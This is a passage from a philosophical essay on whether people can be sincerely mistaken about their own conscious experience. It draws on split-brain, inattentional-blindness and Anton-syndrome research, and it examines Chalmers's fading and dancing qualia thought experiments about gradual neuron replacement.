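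If Joe was still a single subject, his denial could have been false. But there is evidence that split-brain patients often know that something appeared on the left. They can report the presence and position of a stimulus anywhere in view, with either hand and even aloud. De Haan and colleagues suggest that when patients in the early experiments said they saw "nothing", they may have meant that they couldn't identify or name the stimulus. The patients' ability to report that something was there is one reason to think they are still single subjects, but it also makes their denials look less like mistakes about experience.

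A patient's spoken answers and hand responses do not always disagree, either. Yair Pinto and his colleagues found a patient who was better at matching pictures to each other when they were on the left, and better at matching pictures to words when they were on the right. It made no difference whether he answered aloud, with the left hand or with the right. The University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) describes their tests on two patients and their conclusion that consciousness stays undivided. De Haan and eleven colleagues, including Pinto and several people with different views, agreed in their review that the evidence was insufficient to decide. Two conscious subjects in one patient might coordinate their behaviour well enough to look like one, for example by picking up small movements of the eyes or face.

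Results may also vary because surgeons did not cut the same fibres in every patient. *No Disconnection Syndrome after Near-Complete Callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut with one who had kept a small part of it. Only the three with complete cuts showed the usual failures to combine information across the hemispheres.

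It is easier to establish that a split-brain patient can fail to notice how badly he is doing on a task. In *Visual integration across fixation*, a patient called DDC was very poor at saying whether pictures on the two sides matched, but felt very confident about his answers. His error is closer to unawareness of hemianopia than to the denial of an experience.

### People who miss what is in plain view

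Healthy people can also deny having noticed things that were right in front of them. In one experiment, about half of the people counting passes in a basketball film failed to report a woman in a gorilla suit who walked through the game. Researchers have usually assumed that such people didn't see the gorilla at all. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues tested that assumption in five online experiments with about 25,000 people (*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, 2025). Each person could contribute only one useful trial, because people start looking for unexpected objects once they have been asked about one.

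In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared near the edge of the display for a fifth of a second, at the same time as the cross. Of 374 participants, 107 said that they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers told them that there had been a line and asked which side it was on, and 68 of them (63.6%) chose the correct side. Guessing would have given about 50%. In the second experiment, 58.5% of the people who had noticed nothing chose the correct colour.

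To test whether people were cautious about saying they had noticed something, the researchers sometimes left out the extra object. In the fifth experiment, participants counted how often white squares bounced off the edges of the screen, and some were also shown a coloured shape that crossed it for five seconds. Of those shown the shape, 29% said they had noticed nothing, while 7% of those not shown it said they had noticed something. Unbiased participants should make the two kinds of error about equally often, so the group was biased towards answering "no".

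The people who had noticed nothing knew little about the shape. Their sensitivity (d′) was 0.12 for its colour and 0.23 for whether it was a circle or a triangle. An unbiased guesser with those sensitivities would be right about 52% and 55% of the time. They did no better than chance at saying which side the shape had been on.

We also can't tell from these averages how many people had any information. One referee, whose comments appear with Nartker and colleagues' paper, assumed that the 39 people who chose the wrong side in the first experiment were guessing. If so, about 39 others should have guessed correctly, which means that 29 of the 107 knew where the line was and the other 78 were blind to it. Nartker and colleagues reject this calculation because it sorts people into those who saw the line and those who didn't, whereas they think perception and awareness come in degrees. Because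 each person gave only one answer, the data fit the referee's account but also fit one in which all 107 had a little information.

Even if 29 people knew where the line was, they may have answered "no" out of caution rather than because they were mistaken about their experience. They may have glimpsed the line but doubted what they saw, or thought a line wasn't worth calling unusual. They may also have worried that the researchers would think they had neglected the cross.

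People who were certain that they had noticed nothing are better candidates. In the third experiment, 1,634 people said "no", and 204 of them were "highly confident" of it. About 59% of these 204 chose the correct side, which is better than chance. But 18 of them were also highly confident about which side the line was on, and 14 of the 18 were right. The referee thought that these 18 had misread the confidence scale or made a slip. Leaving them out lowers the group's accuracy to about 57%, which is on the border of statistical significance with so few people, so the result would probably not fall to chance, as the referee expected it to. The evidence that people can be confidently wrong about having noticed nothing is therefore weak, but it doesn't all come from those 18.

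Another referee asked whether the correct answers might come from subliminal priming, in which a stimulus affects a person's choice without becoming conscious. Nartker and colleagues tentatively conclude that when healthy people make a deliberate judgment about a stimulus, we should take it as evidence of conscious perception unless there is good reason not to. Phillips, one of the co-authors, reads blindsight in much the same way, but this reading is more plausible here because these participants had no brain damage that might separate visual processing from experience.

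Memory is a further problem, because participants judged the cross before anyone asked them about the line. In *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, Rensink (2025) asks whether people in such experiments fail to experience the object or fail to remember it. Nartker and colleagues allow that some forgetting may occur, but it can't be the full explanation, since people still knew something about the object when they were asked.

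### Missing reports and forgotten experiences

Failing to report an experience, or forgetting it later, is different from sincerely denying it while having it. In 2006 Adrian Owen and his colleagues described a woman who seemed to be in a vegetative state, but whose brain responded like a healthy person's when they asked her to imagine playing tennis. If she was conscious, she had no way to say so, but she never denied it. Anaesthetists have found that some patients under general anaesthesia will squeeze a hand on request if a cuff has kept the muscle-relaxing drug out of that arm. These patients usually remember nothing afterwards. A patient who later says "I felt nothing" may be wrong, but her mistake is about a past experience, which she might have described correctly at the time.

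### Block against Cohen and Dennett

Block's case for experience without access rests largely on evidence from healthy people. In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling flashed twelve letters, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People said they had seen all the letters, but could name only four or five. In other trials, using a method called partial report, a tone sounded just after the letters had gone, and its pitch told people which row to report. They could then name about three of the four letters in that row. They didn't know before the tone which row they would need, so they must have had about three letters from every row, or nine in all, available when it sounded.

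Block concludes that people experienced nearly all the letters in detail, although they could keep only a few available for reasoning and speech. Lamme cites change-blindness experiments that use the same logic, with a cue that can come more than a second after the picture disappears. Block adds that activity in the visual cortex at the back of the brain could support this detailed experience, while frontal regions limit how much of it people can report at once.

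His critics think people clearly experienced a few letters and had only a vague impression of the rest. If so, the tone could have added information to their experience, as Dehaene argues about late cues in general. Evidence also suggests that people overestimate how much detail they see. When De Gardelle, Sackur and Kouider (2009) replaced some of the letters in a display like Sperling's with letter-like shapes, people often still believed they had seen only real letters.

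Sperling's participants did not falsely deny an experience on either reading. They said they had seen all the letters, and Block's argument depends on believing them. If he is right, they had experiences they had not yet accessed, but they could access any row as soon as a tone directed them to it. If his critics are right, the participants mildly overstated what they had seen.

A sincere false denial would need a more lasting failure of access. In his 2001 paper, Block argues that such a failure is possible because any mechanism can break. Suppose some process in the visual cortex produces experience and also normally causes the brain to broadcast the information. Damage could block the broadcast but leave the process running. Block compares people who would refuse to call what remains an experience to someone who calls a change in the skin "sunburn" only if the sun caused it, even though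 something else could put the skin in exactly the same condition.

In *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011), Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett imagine a "perfect experiment" in which a surgeon disconnects the colour-processing area of a man's brain from the rest but keeps it working exactly as before. When he looks at a red apple, this area responds normally, but he says that he sees the apple and no colour. He can't sort apples by colour, and red no longer excites or calms him. According to theories that place colour experience in the colour area alone, he is still experiencing red. Cohen and Dennett object that nothing he could say or do would count for or against this. They conclude that such theories can't be tested, and that a science of consciousness has to study experience through its functions.

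This is a strong objection to anyone who claims to have *observed* an experience with no effects on the rest of the mind. It is weaker against Block, who infers unobserved experiences from a theory that works well in ordinary cases. Scientists often accept what a good theory implies about places they cannot inspect, although ordinary cases alone can't show that Block's theory is better than one in which experience requires access. The claim that the isolated colour area produces *no* experience is just as hard to test. Cohen and Dennett can say that science doesn't need to posit the extra experience, but the surgery would not show that it was absent.

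Their argument also doesn't apply directly to the people in this section. GK's missed pictures could have influenced his other responses, and experiments have found such influence in other extinction patients. Nartker and colleagues' participants could use the line to answer a question. In both cases the information had some effects on behaviour, so researchers can at least look for differences between faint experience and unconscious processing. A defender of Cohen and Dennett's view could accept that some of these people had an experience they did not report, provided it affected the rest of their minds in the right way.

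### What experiments without reports add

When people report what they see, they also attend to it, decide on an answer, remember it and move a hand. Brain activity that accompanies a report might come from any of these processes. Researchers have therefore tried to infer what people experience without asking them.

Frässle and colleagues (2014) showed each eye a different pattern, so people saw the two alternately, a phenomenon called binocular rivalry. The patterns drifted in opposite directions, and the eyes tend to follow whichever one the person is seeing, so the researchers could tell from eye movements when the experience changed. When people pressed buttons to report the changes, frontal areas were much more active. When they only watched, most of that extra activity disappeared, although what they saw kept alternating.

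This makes it less likely that all the frontal activity in earlier experiments was necessary for experience. In GK's scans, too, some of the extra frontal activity on trials where he saw both pictures may have come from judging and reporting that there were two.

The method still depends on reports at an earlier stage. Researchers trust the eye movements because these matched what people said in other trials, but the eyes may sometimes follow a pattern that the person isn't conscious of. People who have been told not to report can also still think about what they see. Block has made this criticism himself and argued that researchers need to remove the thinking as well as the button presses. Unless they do, these experiments separate experience from report but not from access.

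They would also be hard to use on extinction. If researchers stopped asking GK what he saw, they would no longer know on which trials he had missed the left picture. The researchers would need a sign of experience that did not depend on his answers, and they would have to trust it on the trials where his answers contradicted it.

### Where the evidence is strongest

In extinction, the brain can process a picture in detail without the patient reporting it. This gives little support to the idea that the patient experienced it, since masked words also receive detailed processing and the missed pictures produced weaker activity than the seen ones. Hartmann's patient, by contrast, reported the words and faces correctly and denied only that he had *seen* them. His answers show access, but he couldn't tell light from dark, so it is doubtful that he had normal visual experience even in his good patch.

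Unreported experience is more likely in split-brain patients and in inattentional blindness. It would be surprising if a hemisphere that could read "Texas" and draw a hat supported no experience, although the subject who had that experience may not be the one who spoke. Some of Nartker and colleagues' participants probably glimpsed the line before saying they had noticed nothing. Most of them could have been cautious or forgetful. The few who were certain they had noticed nothing come closest here to healthy people sincerely denying an experience they had, but the evidence about them comes from a small difference in a group's guesses.

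GK's recovery might have provided more direct evidence. When he began to see left-hand pictures he would previously have missed, researchers could have asked him whether they looked like something new. If he had answered that such pictures had been there all along and he had only now started to count them, his earlier denials would look false. He might have been misremembering, but the answer would be hard to dismiss if a patient gave it repeatedly during recovery, before he knew which pictures he had missed.

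## What would happen to experience if neurons were replaced one by one?

Brain damage usually changes what people can do as well as what they experience. The man who reported a white coat could not recognise a pair of scissors, and GK failed to report pictures that healthy people would have reported. So when a patient seems to be wrong about his experience, the damage that changed the experience may also have impaired his judgment. The thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces neurons one by one avoids this complication. Each artificial part does exactly what the old neuron did, so the person keeps talking and acting as before, whatever happens to his experience.

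### Where the thought experiment came from

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a machine could copy the pattern of firing in a person's neurons and still have no mind, because it would lack the brain's power to produce one. In reply, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined circuit chips replacing more and more of your brain cells, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaces. If Searle was right, Pylyshyn wrote, you would probably go on speaking exactly as you do now, but you would eventually stop meaning anything by it. He found it astonishing that anyone would believe this.

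Pylyshyn was concerned with meaning rather than experience, and did not build a systematic argument on the story. Chalmers (1995) writes in *The Conscious Mind* that Steven Savitt in 1982 and Tom Cuda in 1985 came closer to the argument philosophers now discuss, although they drew somewhat different conclusions from his.

*What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (Özkural, 2018) recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec also described such a replacement and thought that experience would not change. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky held a similar view about simulated brains. He reasoned that an exact simulation of a brain would claim to be conscious, and that we would have no reason to think it was lying. Özkural replies that experience may be physically distinct from the electrical signals it accompanies. If so, the simulation could sincerely claim to be conscious and be mistaken. Defending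 Minsky's conclusion requires showing that such a mistake is implausible, which Chalmers tried to do.

### Same workings, different material

A system's functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers explains that you can specify this pattern without saying what the parts are made of. You give the number of parts and the number of states each part can be in. You also describe how each part's next state depends on the current states of all the parts and on any outside input, and how the system's outputs depend on the parts' current states.

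Suppose Ann and Ben sit next to a button, each with one arm lowered. Whenever someone presses the button, Ann raises her arm if it was down and lowers it if it was up. Ben does the same, but only if Ann's arm was up just before the press. If both arms were up, Ben also rings a bell.

| Press | Ann's arm before the press | Ben's arm before the press | Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Down | Down | Silent |
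| Second | Up | Down | Silent |
| Third | Down | Up | Silent |
| Fourth | Up | Up | Rings |

After the fourth press both arms are down again, so the bell rings on every fourth press. Two electrical switches could work the same way, with "on" and "off" in place of "up" and "down". The pair of switches would then be a functional isomorph of the pair of people, meaning its parts have the same causal relations to one another. The two systems must also be in corresponding states. If Ann and Ben had already counted three presses and the switches had counted none, the next press would ring only Ann and Ben's bell.

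Two systems can behave alike without having the same functional organization. A wheel with four notches that rings a bell once per turn could sound the same as Ann and Ben from the next room, but the wheel is one part with four states, while Ann and Ben are two parts with two states each. For a brain, Chalmers requires a description detailed enough to determine everything the person is disposed to do, and he thinks the level of individual neurons is probably enough.

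Ann and Ben also show how a gradual replacement would work. If a switch takes Ann's place, it has to raise a flag when it turns on, because Ben is watching for a raised arm. Once a second switch has taken Ben's place, a wire between the two can replace the flag. Similarly, the first chip in Chalmers's story needs tiny devices to detect the chemical and electrical signals that used to reach the neuron, and others to send the right signals on. When chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, an ordinary digital connection can link them. The surgeon continues until no neurons are left, also replacing any supporting cells that turn out to matter.

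Chalmers defends the principle of organisational invariance, according to which any functional isomorph of a conscious system, at this level of detail, has experiences of exactly the same kind. The principle would be false if an isomorph could have no experience or different experience, such as seeing blue where the original sees red. Philosophers call these possibilities absent qualia and inverted qualia, "qualia" meaning the qualities of experience.

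### Searle's three outcomes

Searle returned to the subject in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, where he asks you to imagine that your brain is deteriorating and you are slowly going blind. Your doctors put silicon chips into your visual cortex, and your sight comes back. The deterioration continues, and they keep adding chips until your whole brain has been replaced. Searle describes three things that might happen to you, in a passage that Dennett (1993) quotes at length in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*.

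You might keep all your thoughts, experiences and memories, with every link between stimulus, experience, judgment and report still working. Searle thought this outcome was logically possible but "empirically absurd".

Or your experience might shrink while your behaviour stayed the same. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." The first link has failed because the object no longer causes a visual experience, and the last has failed because your voice says the opposite of what you believe. But the middle link is intact, because you know that you are blind. You are never wrong about your experience, even though every report you give about it is false.

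In the third outcome, your mental life continues unchanged, but your body gradually becomes paralysed and the doctors give you up for dead. Only the link from judgment to report has failed. You would resemble Owen's patient who imagined playing tennis, if she was conscious, and like her you would have made no false statement. Chalmers sets this outcome aside because a paralysed person no longer behaves as the original did, so the chips have not preserved the original's functional organisation.

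Searle took the second outcome to be a case in which the chips copy the brain's inputs and outputs but not its power to produce consciousness. Dennett objects that this doesn't follow, because as you fade away, a new consciousness that uses your name and has your memories may be taking over your body. The voice you hear would then belong to someone who does see a red object and is reporting it truthfully. As with the split-brain patients, a contradiction between what one subject believes and what is said aloud might mean that there are two subjects, neither of them wrong. Dennett adds that Searle gives us no way to find out, since the doctors could not tell the second outcome from the first and you could not tell whether anyone else was there.

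Dennett's objection shows that the story leaves open whether chips can produce experience. He claims only that a second consciousness is logically possible.

### The fading qualia argument

None of Searle's outcomes includes a person who is mistaken about his own experience. Chalmers argues that if the final silicon system had no experience, there would have to be such a person at some stage of the replacement. He considers this implausible and presents it as a reason to reject the view that the silicon system would have no experience.

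1. Suppose that a silicon system, Robot, is a functional isomorph of a conscious person but has no experience at all.
2. Then there could be a series of systems running from the person to Robot, each with one more neuron replaced than the last. Every system in the series is a functional isomorph of the person.
3. The person has rich experience and Robot has none. So either experience disappears suddenly at some step, or it fades over many steps.
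4. Sudden disappearance is very implausible.
5. If experience fades, then some system in the middle still has experience, but much less than it says and judges itself to have.
6. It is very implausible that a conscious, rational being with nothing wrong in its functioning could be so mistaken.
7. So it is very implausible that Robot has no experience.

Chalmers supports the fourth step by saying that the loss of a whole field of experience with one neuron would require a break in the laws of nature unlike any we know. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, rejects the choice in the third step, on the grounds that there may be no definite fact about when experience ends. The rest of the argument is about the system in the middle, which Chalmers calls Joe. (He has nothing to do with the split-brain patient Joe who drew the cowboy hat.)

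Chalmers imagines that the original person has a headache at a noisy basketball game. Joe is at the same game, with about half of his neurons replaced.

| | What the original person experiences | What Joe experiences | What Joe says and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniforms** | Bright red | Faded pink | They are bright red |
| **Shades of red** | Many different shades | Many of them look the same | There are many different shades |
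| **Crowd** | A loud roar | A distant rumble | It is too loud |
| **Headache** | Throbbing pain | The mildest twinge | It is throbbing |

These details are only an illustration, and Chalmers allows that experience might fade in ways we can't imagine. But if experience fades rather than vanishing all at once, it has to stop being bright before it is gone, and lose fine distinctions before coarse ones.

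Joe would make false claims about nearly everything he experiences. Unlike every patient with Anton syndrome described so far, his brain would still make full use of the information from his eyes. If you gave him two slightly different red cards, he could sort them correctly every time. He would say that they looked different, even though they looked the same to him.

Reinterpreting Joe's words would not make all his claims true. If he uses "bright red" to mean faded pink, he may be right that the uniforms look bright red. But he also claims that the two cards look different to him, and if they look the same, that claim is false whatever he means by "red". Chalmers accepts something like this reinterpretation for inverted qualia. A man who sees blue wherever others see red, and calls it "red", is not systematically wrong because, unlike Joe, he experiences a difference wherever he claims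 to.

### Why Chalmers finds Joe implausible

Joe cannot correct his mistakes by paying more attention. Since he is an isomorph of the original person, he will have the same thoughts that the original would, including "let me look again more carefully", and will reach the same conclusions. Chalmers calls him "utterly out of touch with his conscious experience".

Chalmers argues that in every familiar case, conscious beings with the right concepts can make reasonable judgments about their experience, unless they are distracted or their reasoning is impaired. He excludes patients who deny their blindness because he thinks their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe reasons as well as the original person does. When experience is dimmer or less rich in ordinary life, something else about the mind differs too, but in Joe's case only the experience has faded. As you fall asleep, your experience dims,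 but you also stop believing that you are wide awake. A dog has less rich colour experience than a person and is also worse at telling colours apart.

These examples give Chalmers less support than he suggests, because experience and functioning change together in all of them. They fit his view that experience depends on functional organisation, but they also fit the view that it depends on living neurons, since a person's neurons change what they do when the person falls asleep. To tell the two views apart, we would need a case in which the material changed but the organisation did not, and nobody has observed one. What we know about rational people comes from people who have had none of their neurons replaced.

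The argument assumes in its sixth step that rational people can't be systematically wrong about their experience, and draws a conclusion about silicon from that premise. It therefore offers no new evidence for the premise, and someone who already thinks such mistakes are possible has no reason to be troubled by Joe's case.

The argument still shows both sides that if experience depends on what a brain is made of as well as how it works, and if it can fade gradually, then a rational, attentive person could be wrong about their own experience. Anyone who holds that experience requires biological neurons has to accept this or explain why replacement would never produce someone like Joe, whose experience has faded but who still believes it is vivid.

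### Could Joe know the truth and be unable to say it?

In Searle's second outcome, Joe would not be mistaken about his experience. He would know that it was fading, and only his spoken reports would be wrong. Chalmers replies that no part of Joe could hold this knowledge.

When the doctors have replaced only the visual cortex, the rest of the brain still consists of neurons. The chips send out the same signals as the old cortex did, so each of those neurons does exactly what it would do if the subject could see. If he is nevertheless thinking "I'm going blind" and feels amazed and horrified, it is unclear what in his head could correspond to that thought. The neurons can't account for it, because they are in the same states as those of someone calmly looking at a red object. For Searle, at least, the chips can't either, because he would hardly credit them with supporting new beliefs.

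If the subject noticed his experience changing as his neurons were replaced, his thoughts would have to change completely while his brain kept working in the same way. Chalmers compares the subject's original thought, "Nice basketball game", with the new one, "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" If a change of material could turn one into the other, thought would be disconnected from everything that happens in the brain. Only someone who believed in a separate, non-physical mind could comfortably accept that.

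I find this reply convincing against the story as Searle tells it. When paralysed or locked-in people know something they can't say, their brains work differently from those of people who don't know it, and a scanner can sometimes detect the difference. Searle's subject, by contrast, would have knowledge that made no difference to anything his brain did.

However, the reply and the claim that Joe is mistaken both assume that beliefs depend on how a brain functions. On this functional view, to believe that the uniforms are bright red is to be in a state with certain causes and effects: light of a certain kind produces it, and it leads to certain inferences, memories and remarks. Joe's state has all of these causes and effects, so he has the belief. Searle rejects this view. According to Dennett's review, Searle thinks that a brain state can be about something only if its content could in principle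 become conscious. If Searle is right, Robot has no beliefs and judges nothing when it says "bright red", much as Pylyshyn had said in 1980.

Searle could therefore say that Joe's beliefs fade along with his experience, and that more and more of what he says expresses no judgment. Joe would then be less mistaken, but he can still explain why he prefers the red uniforms, and notice and correct a contradiction in what he has said. It would be odd to deny that he believes what he is saying while he does this, especially as he is still conscious and many of the neurons involved may be his own.

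### A switch between two circuits

The fading qualia argument would show, at most, that Robot has some experience. It doesn't rule out that Robot sees blue where the original person sees red. The systems between them might see shades of purple. On Chalmers's view they would not be systematically wrong, for the same reason that the man with inverted colours is not. Chalmers addresses this case with a companion argument, the dancing qualia argument.

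1. Suppose that a person sees red when he looks at an apple, and that his silicon isomorph sees blue.
2. Consider the systems with 10%, 20%, 30% and so on of the brain replaced. Ten changes too small to notice can't add up to the difference between red and blue. So two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences, although they differ in only a tenth of their parts.
3. Take the person to be one of these systems and call the other Bill. Where the person has a certain circuit of neurons, Bill has a silicon circuit that does the same job. The person sees red and Bill, say, sees blue.
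4. A surgeon puts a copy of Bill's silicon circuit into the person's head as a backup, with a switch that determines which circuit is connected to the rest of the brain.
5. When someone flips the switch, the person becomes just like Bill, apart from an idle circuit of neurons. So the apple, which looked red to him, now looks blue. Flipping the switch back and forth makes the two colours alternate, or "dance".
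6. Both circuits do the same job, so everything else in his brain goes on as if nobody had touched the switch. He is not startled, his attention doesn't waver, and he forms no belief that anything has changed.
7. It is extremely implausible that a rational person who is paying full attention could miss such a change.

The argument concerns a tenth of the brain because replacing too much at once might create a new person. If the switch changed half of the brain, the person who saw blue might never have seen the red, so it would be unsurprising that he noticed no change. Chalmers thinks the figure could perhaps go as high as 20 or 25%. Less than a tenth might be enough if colour experience depends mainly on a small area of the visual cortex, since the surgeon could then replace that whole area in one step.

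Chalmers admits that the argument can't exclude an isomorph whose reds are all very slightly darker than the original's, because the change at each step could be too small to notice. Nor can it exclude changes at the edge of the visual field, where the person isn't paying attention. He thinks it would be odd for the laws of nature to have exceptions in these cases.

He also gives a more unsettling reason to reject dancing qualia. The molecules in our neurons change all the time while the neurons keep doing the same job. If experience depended on such details, the colours we experience might be changing now without our noticing. But someone who thinks that experience requires neurons can reply that it depends on living nerve tissue, and that a neuron remains living nerve tissue when some of its molecules change.

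Chalmers at first considered the dancing qualia argument the stronger of his two arguments. It also works against absent qualia if the switch makes experience alternate between vivid and faded, and he thought a sudden change in experience would be even harder to miss than a gradual loss. Mogensen reports that Chalmers now regards fading qualia as the stronger argument. *Let's Dance!*, by van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, argues that the dancing qualia argument fails because it equivocates.

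One reason to prefer the fading argument is that the person with the switch may be making a smaller mistake than Joe. After the flip he sees blue and calls it "red". By Chalmers's own standard, this doesn't make him systematically wrong about his present experience. He is wrong only in thinking that it hasn't changed. To notice the change, he would have to compare the blue apple with his memory of the red one, and if remembering a colour uses the same circuit as seeing it, the remembered apple may have turned blue as well. In Michel and colleagues' similar explanation of unawareness of hemianopia, the patient finds no difference because the remembered view lacks the same half as the present one. Özkural similarly suggests that simulated brains would re-enact old memories with a new "texture" and so have no memory of how things used to feel.

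Chalmers could reply that we notice a sudden change directly, without searching our memory. But experiencing red and then blue is not the same as experiencing a change from red to blue. When a traffic light changes, the brain registers the change, which is probably part of why we notice it. The brain registers no change when someone flips the switch, so the person might have two different experiences in a row without experiencing the difference between them.

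Joe can't be excused in this way, because when he says that two shades of red look different to him, he is wrong about what he is experiencing at that moment. If the switch makes experience alternate between vivid and faded, the person makes Joe's mistake whenever his experience is faded. That version is therefore hard to accept mainly for the same reason as Joe's case.

### What kind of impossibility?

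Chalmers distinguishes what is logically possible from what the laws of nature allow, and he does not claim that Joe is logically impossible. In *The Conscious Mind* he gives the example of a plate dropped in a vacuum near the surface of a planet. The idea that it flies upward involves no contradiction, but the laws of nature forbid it. In his view, the same is true of Robot without experience. We can describe it coherently, but it could not exist in a world with our laws.

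Chalmers is therefore not moved by philosophers who find it easy to imagine an isomorph without experience. Block's best-known example replaces neurons with the population of China, each person following simple rules and communicating by radio. It seems absurd that this crowd could have an experience. Chalmers answers that it seems just as absurd that a lump of grey matter could have one, and yet it does. He suggests that if the population were sped up by a factor of a million or so and shrunk to the size of a head, it would look a lot like a brain with tiny people in place of neurons. His argument applies to this case too, since we can imagine the tiny people replacing the neurons one at a time. Anyone who remains certain that the crowd would feel nothing can instead take the argument as a reason to believe that Joe is possible.

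Even a proof that Joe was logically impossible would not show that Robot is logically bound to be conscious. The argument starts with a person who has experience, and we know such people exist because we are among them, not because logic requires it. Chalmers therefore says that the right functional organisation always brings experience with it by a law of nature, and he leaves open whether experience is something more than that organisation. He calls this view nonreductive functionalism.

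The principle is also conditional: if a system without neurons were a functional isomorph of a person's brain, it would have the same experiences as the person. As Mogensen points out, this could be true even if no such system could ever exist. A technical obstacle to making the chips would therefore not refute the principle, although it would leave fewer systems to apply it to.

Chalmers does not claim to have proved the principle. He compares his thought experiments to Schrödinger's cat, which gave every interpretation of quantum mechanics something awkward to explain without settling which was right. His opponents can still reject the principle by accepting that Joe is possible, or that experience could vanish with a single neuron, though he thinks either is hard to accept. A person with strong independent evidence that experience depends on the chemistry of living cells could reasonably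 accept one of them anyway.

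## Could a rational person be as wrong as a patient who denies blindness?

Chalmers finds it very implausible that Joe, a rational person, could experience faded pink and sincerely call it bright red. But some people with Anton syndrome may be even more wrong, because they say they can see and may have no visual experience at all. If a stroke can cause an error like this, it isn't obvious why replacing neurons could not.

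Chalmers answers that people who deny their blindness are no longer fully rational. When someone's mechanisms for forming beliefs are impaired, he writes, "anything goes", and they might believe they are Napoleon or that the moon is pink. Joe, by contrast, is sensible in conversation, his beliefs follow from one another as well as anyone's do, and he doesn't invent things to fill gaps. So Chalmers accepts that some people can be massively mistaken about their experience, but denies that a rational person with unimpaired cognitive mechanisms can be.

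### Joe and the patient compared

| | A patient with Anton syndrome | Joe |
|---|---|---|
| **What is lost** | Sight, and perhaps all visual experience | No abilities, but much of the vividness and detail of experience in every sense |
| **General reasoning** | Often poor or untested, but good in at least one patient | As good as the original person's |
| **Response to correction** | Goes on claiming to see after failing simple tests of sight | Passes every test, so nobody has grounds to correct him |
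| **Damaged mechanism** | Usually the visual cortex, and perhaps whatever would normally register the loss | None that an examination of his brain's workings could find |

Patients who deny a deficit such as blindness are typically wrong about that one deficit and don't have unrelated delusions. Block (2023), in *The Border between Seeing and Thinking*, notes that people with anosognosia can deny one deficit while complaining about others. If brain damage had made them ready to believe anything, their mistakes should be more widespread.

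But Chalmers can drop the Napoleon example and keep his point. A single fault is enough to make a patient wrong about his sight. On Michel and colleagues' account, he may be unable to form the expectation that would have revealed his loss of sight. Joe has no such fault, because his chips do exactly what the neurons they replaced did.

The difference in how Joe and the patients respond to correction is more of a problem for Chalmers. The woman who walked into objects and maintained that she could see them had plenty of evidence against her belief and did not use it. Joe can sort shades of red as well as he ever could, so the only evidence against his belief is the experience itself. If that experience never influences what he thinks, he can reason perfectly and still be wrong.

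So Chalmers is right that Joe is not irrational in the way the patient is, but being rational may not protect Joe from this kind of mistake. Chalmers would reply that Joe's experience is itself the best evidence he could have, and that a conscious and rational person should be able to use it.

### Is Joe's introspection working?

Block argues that Joe does have something wrong with his introspection. An experience of pink normally enables a person to judge that they are experiencing pink. Joe experiences pink but judges that he is experiencing bright red, and he makes similar mistakes about nearly everything he experiences. Block asks why this should not count as a malfunction.

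The answer depends on what "malfunction" means. Suppose a car's fuel gauge uses a float, and someone fills the tank with water. The float rises and the needle points to "full", as they would with petrol. A mechanic who tests the gauge will find nothing wrong with it, but a driver who relies on it will wrongly believe the car has fuel. Joe's introspection is like this gauge. Its parts affect one another normally, but it no longer gives him correct beliefs about his experience.

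Chalmers's argument depends on counting Joe as healthy because his parts have normal causes and effects. Block sees no neutral reason to prefer that standard to one that also requires Joe's judgments to match his experiences. Someone who already believed that functional organisation determines experience would prefer Chalmers's standard, but the argument is supposed to establish that claim, so Block concludes that it begs the question.

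Chalmers could avoid the word "malfunction" and instead list the conditions that make introspection unreliable, such as distraction and self-deception. Block replies that leaving Joe's condition off the list would beg the question again. To find out which conditions belong on the list, researchers would have to study empirically how experiences lead to judgments.

Block's main medical example is unawareness of paralysis. He has watched videos of patients who say they are moving an arm they can see is still. He thinks such a patient may be experiencing the arm as motionless while claiming the opposite. The videos are weak evidence of a mistake about experience because, as Block acknowledges, nobody in them asked the patients whether they had the experience of moving.

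He also grants that these patients are irrational in one respect, since not knowing that a leg is paralysed makes them fall over. But he thinks a person could be cut off from their own experience without being irrational. Reasoning and deciding are different processes from perceiving, and all three might work well in someone whose experiences had stopped influencing their judgments.

### A better case for Chalmers

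Chalmers can state his premise without calling anything a malfunction, by saying that when people are badly wrong about their present experience, their brains are also working differently from usual. Patients with Anton syndrome have damaged brains, and a distracted person is attending to something else. Joe would be an exception, because his brain works exactly as it would if he were right. This version of the premise generalises from known cases and doesn't assume that organisation is all that matters.

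The known cases are also much less extreme than Joe's. Patients with Anton syndrome can generally hear the doctor's questions and feel objects in their hands, and there is no sign that they are wrong about those experiences. They also can't recognise a pair of scissors by sight. No known patient is wrong about every sense at once and still able to do everything a healthy person can. A human example of Joe would have to combine one patient's false beliefs with another patient's abilities.

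Mogensen accepts that Chalmers needs to state his assumptions about introspection more clearly and support them better. But he finds Joe's case so bizarre that he would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

Joe's mistake could be limited to vision, however. The surgeon might replace only the neurons that carry visual information. If Joe then lost all visual experience but kept his other experiences, he would resemble a patient with Anton syndrome, except that he could still use information from his eyes. Mogensen says Chalmers has to explain why this case would be much harder to accept than Anton syndrome, which actually happens.

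Chalmers's best answer is again that Joe's brain works normally. But Joe's failure to notice the loss may still have an explanation. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel offers a deliberately crude model in which introspection takes place near the front of the brain and receives signals from the visual cortex at the back. Schwitzgebel sees nothing absurd in the idea that introspection would miss a change to the back of the brain that altered experience but left those signals the same.

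This model shows how Joe's mistake could happen, but it works only if experience can change while its effects on the rest of the brain stay the same. Chalmers's opponents have to accept that anyway if they think chips could do a neuron's job without supporting experience.

### Does the rule apply to a brain that is half silicon?

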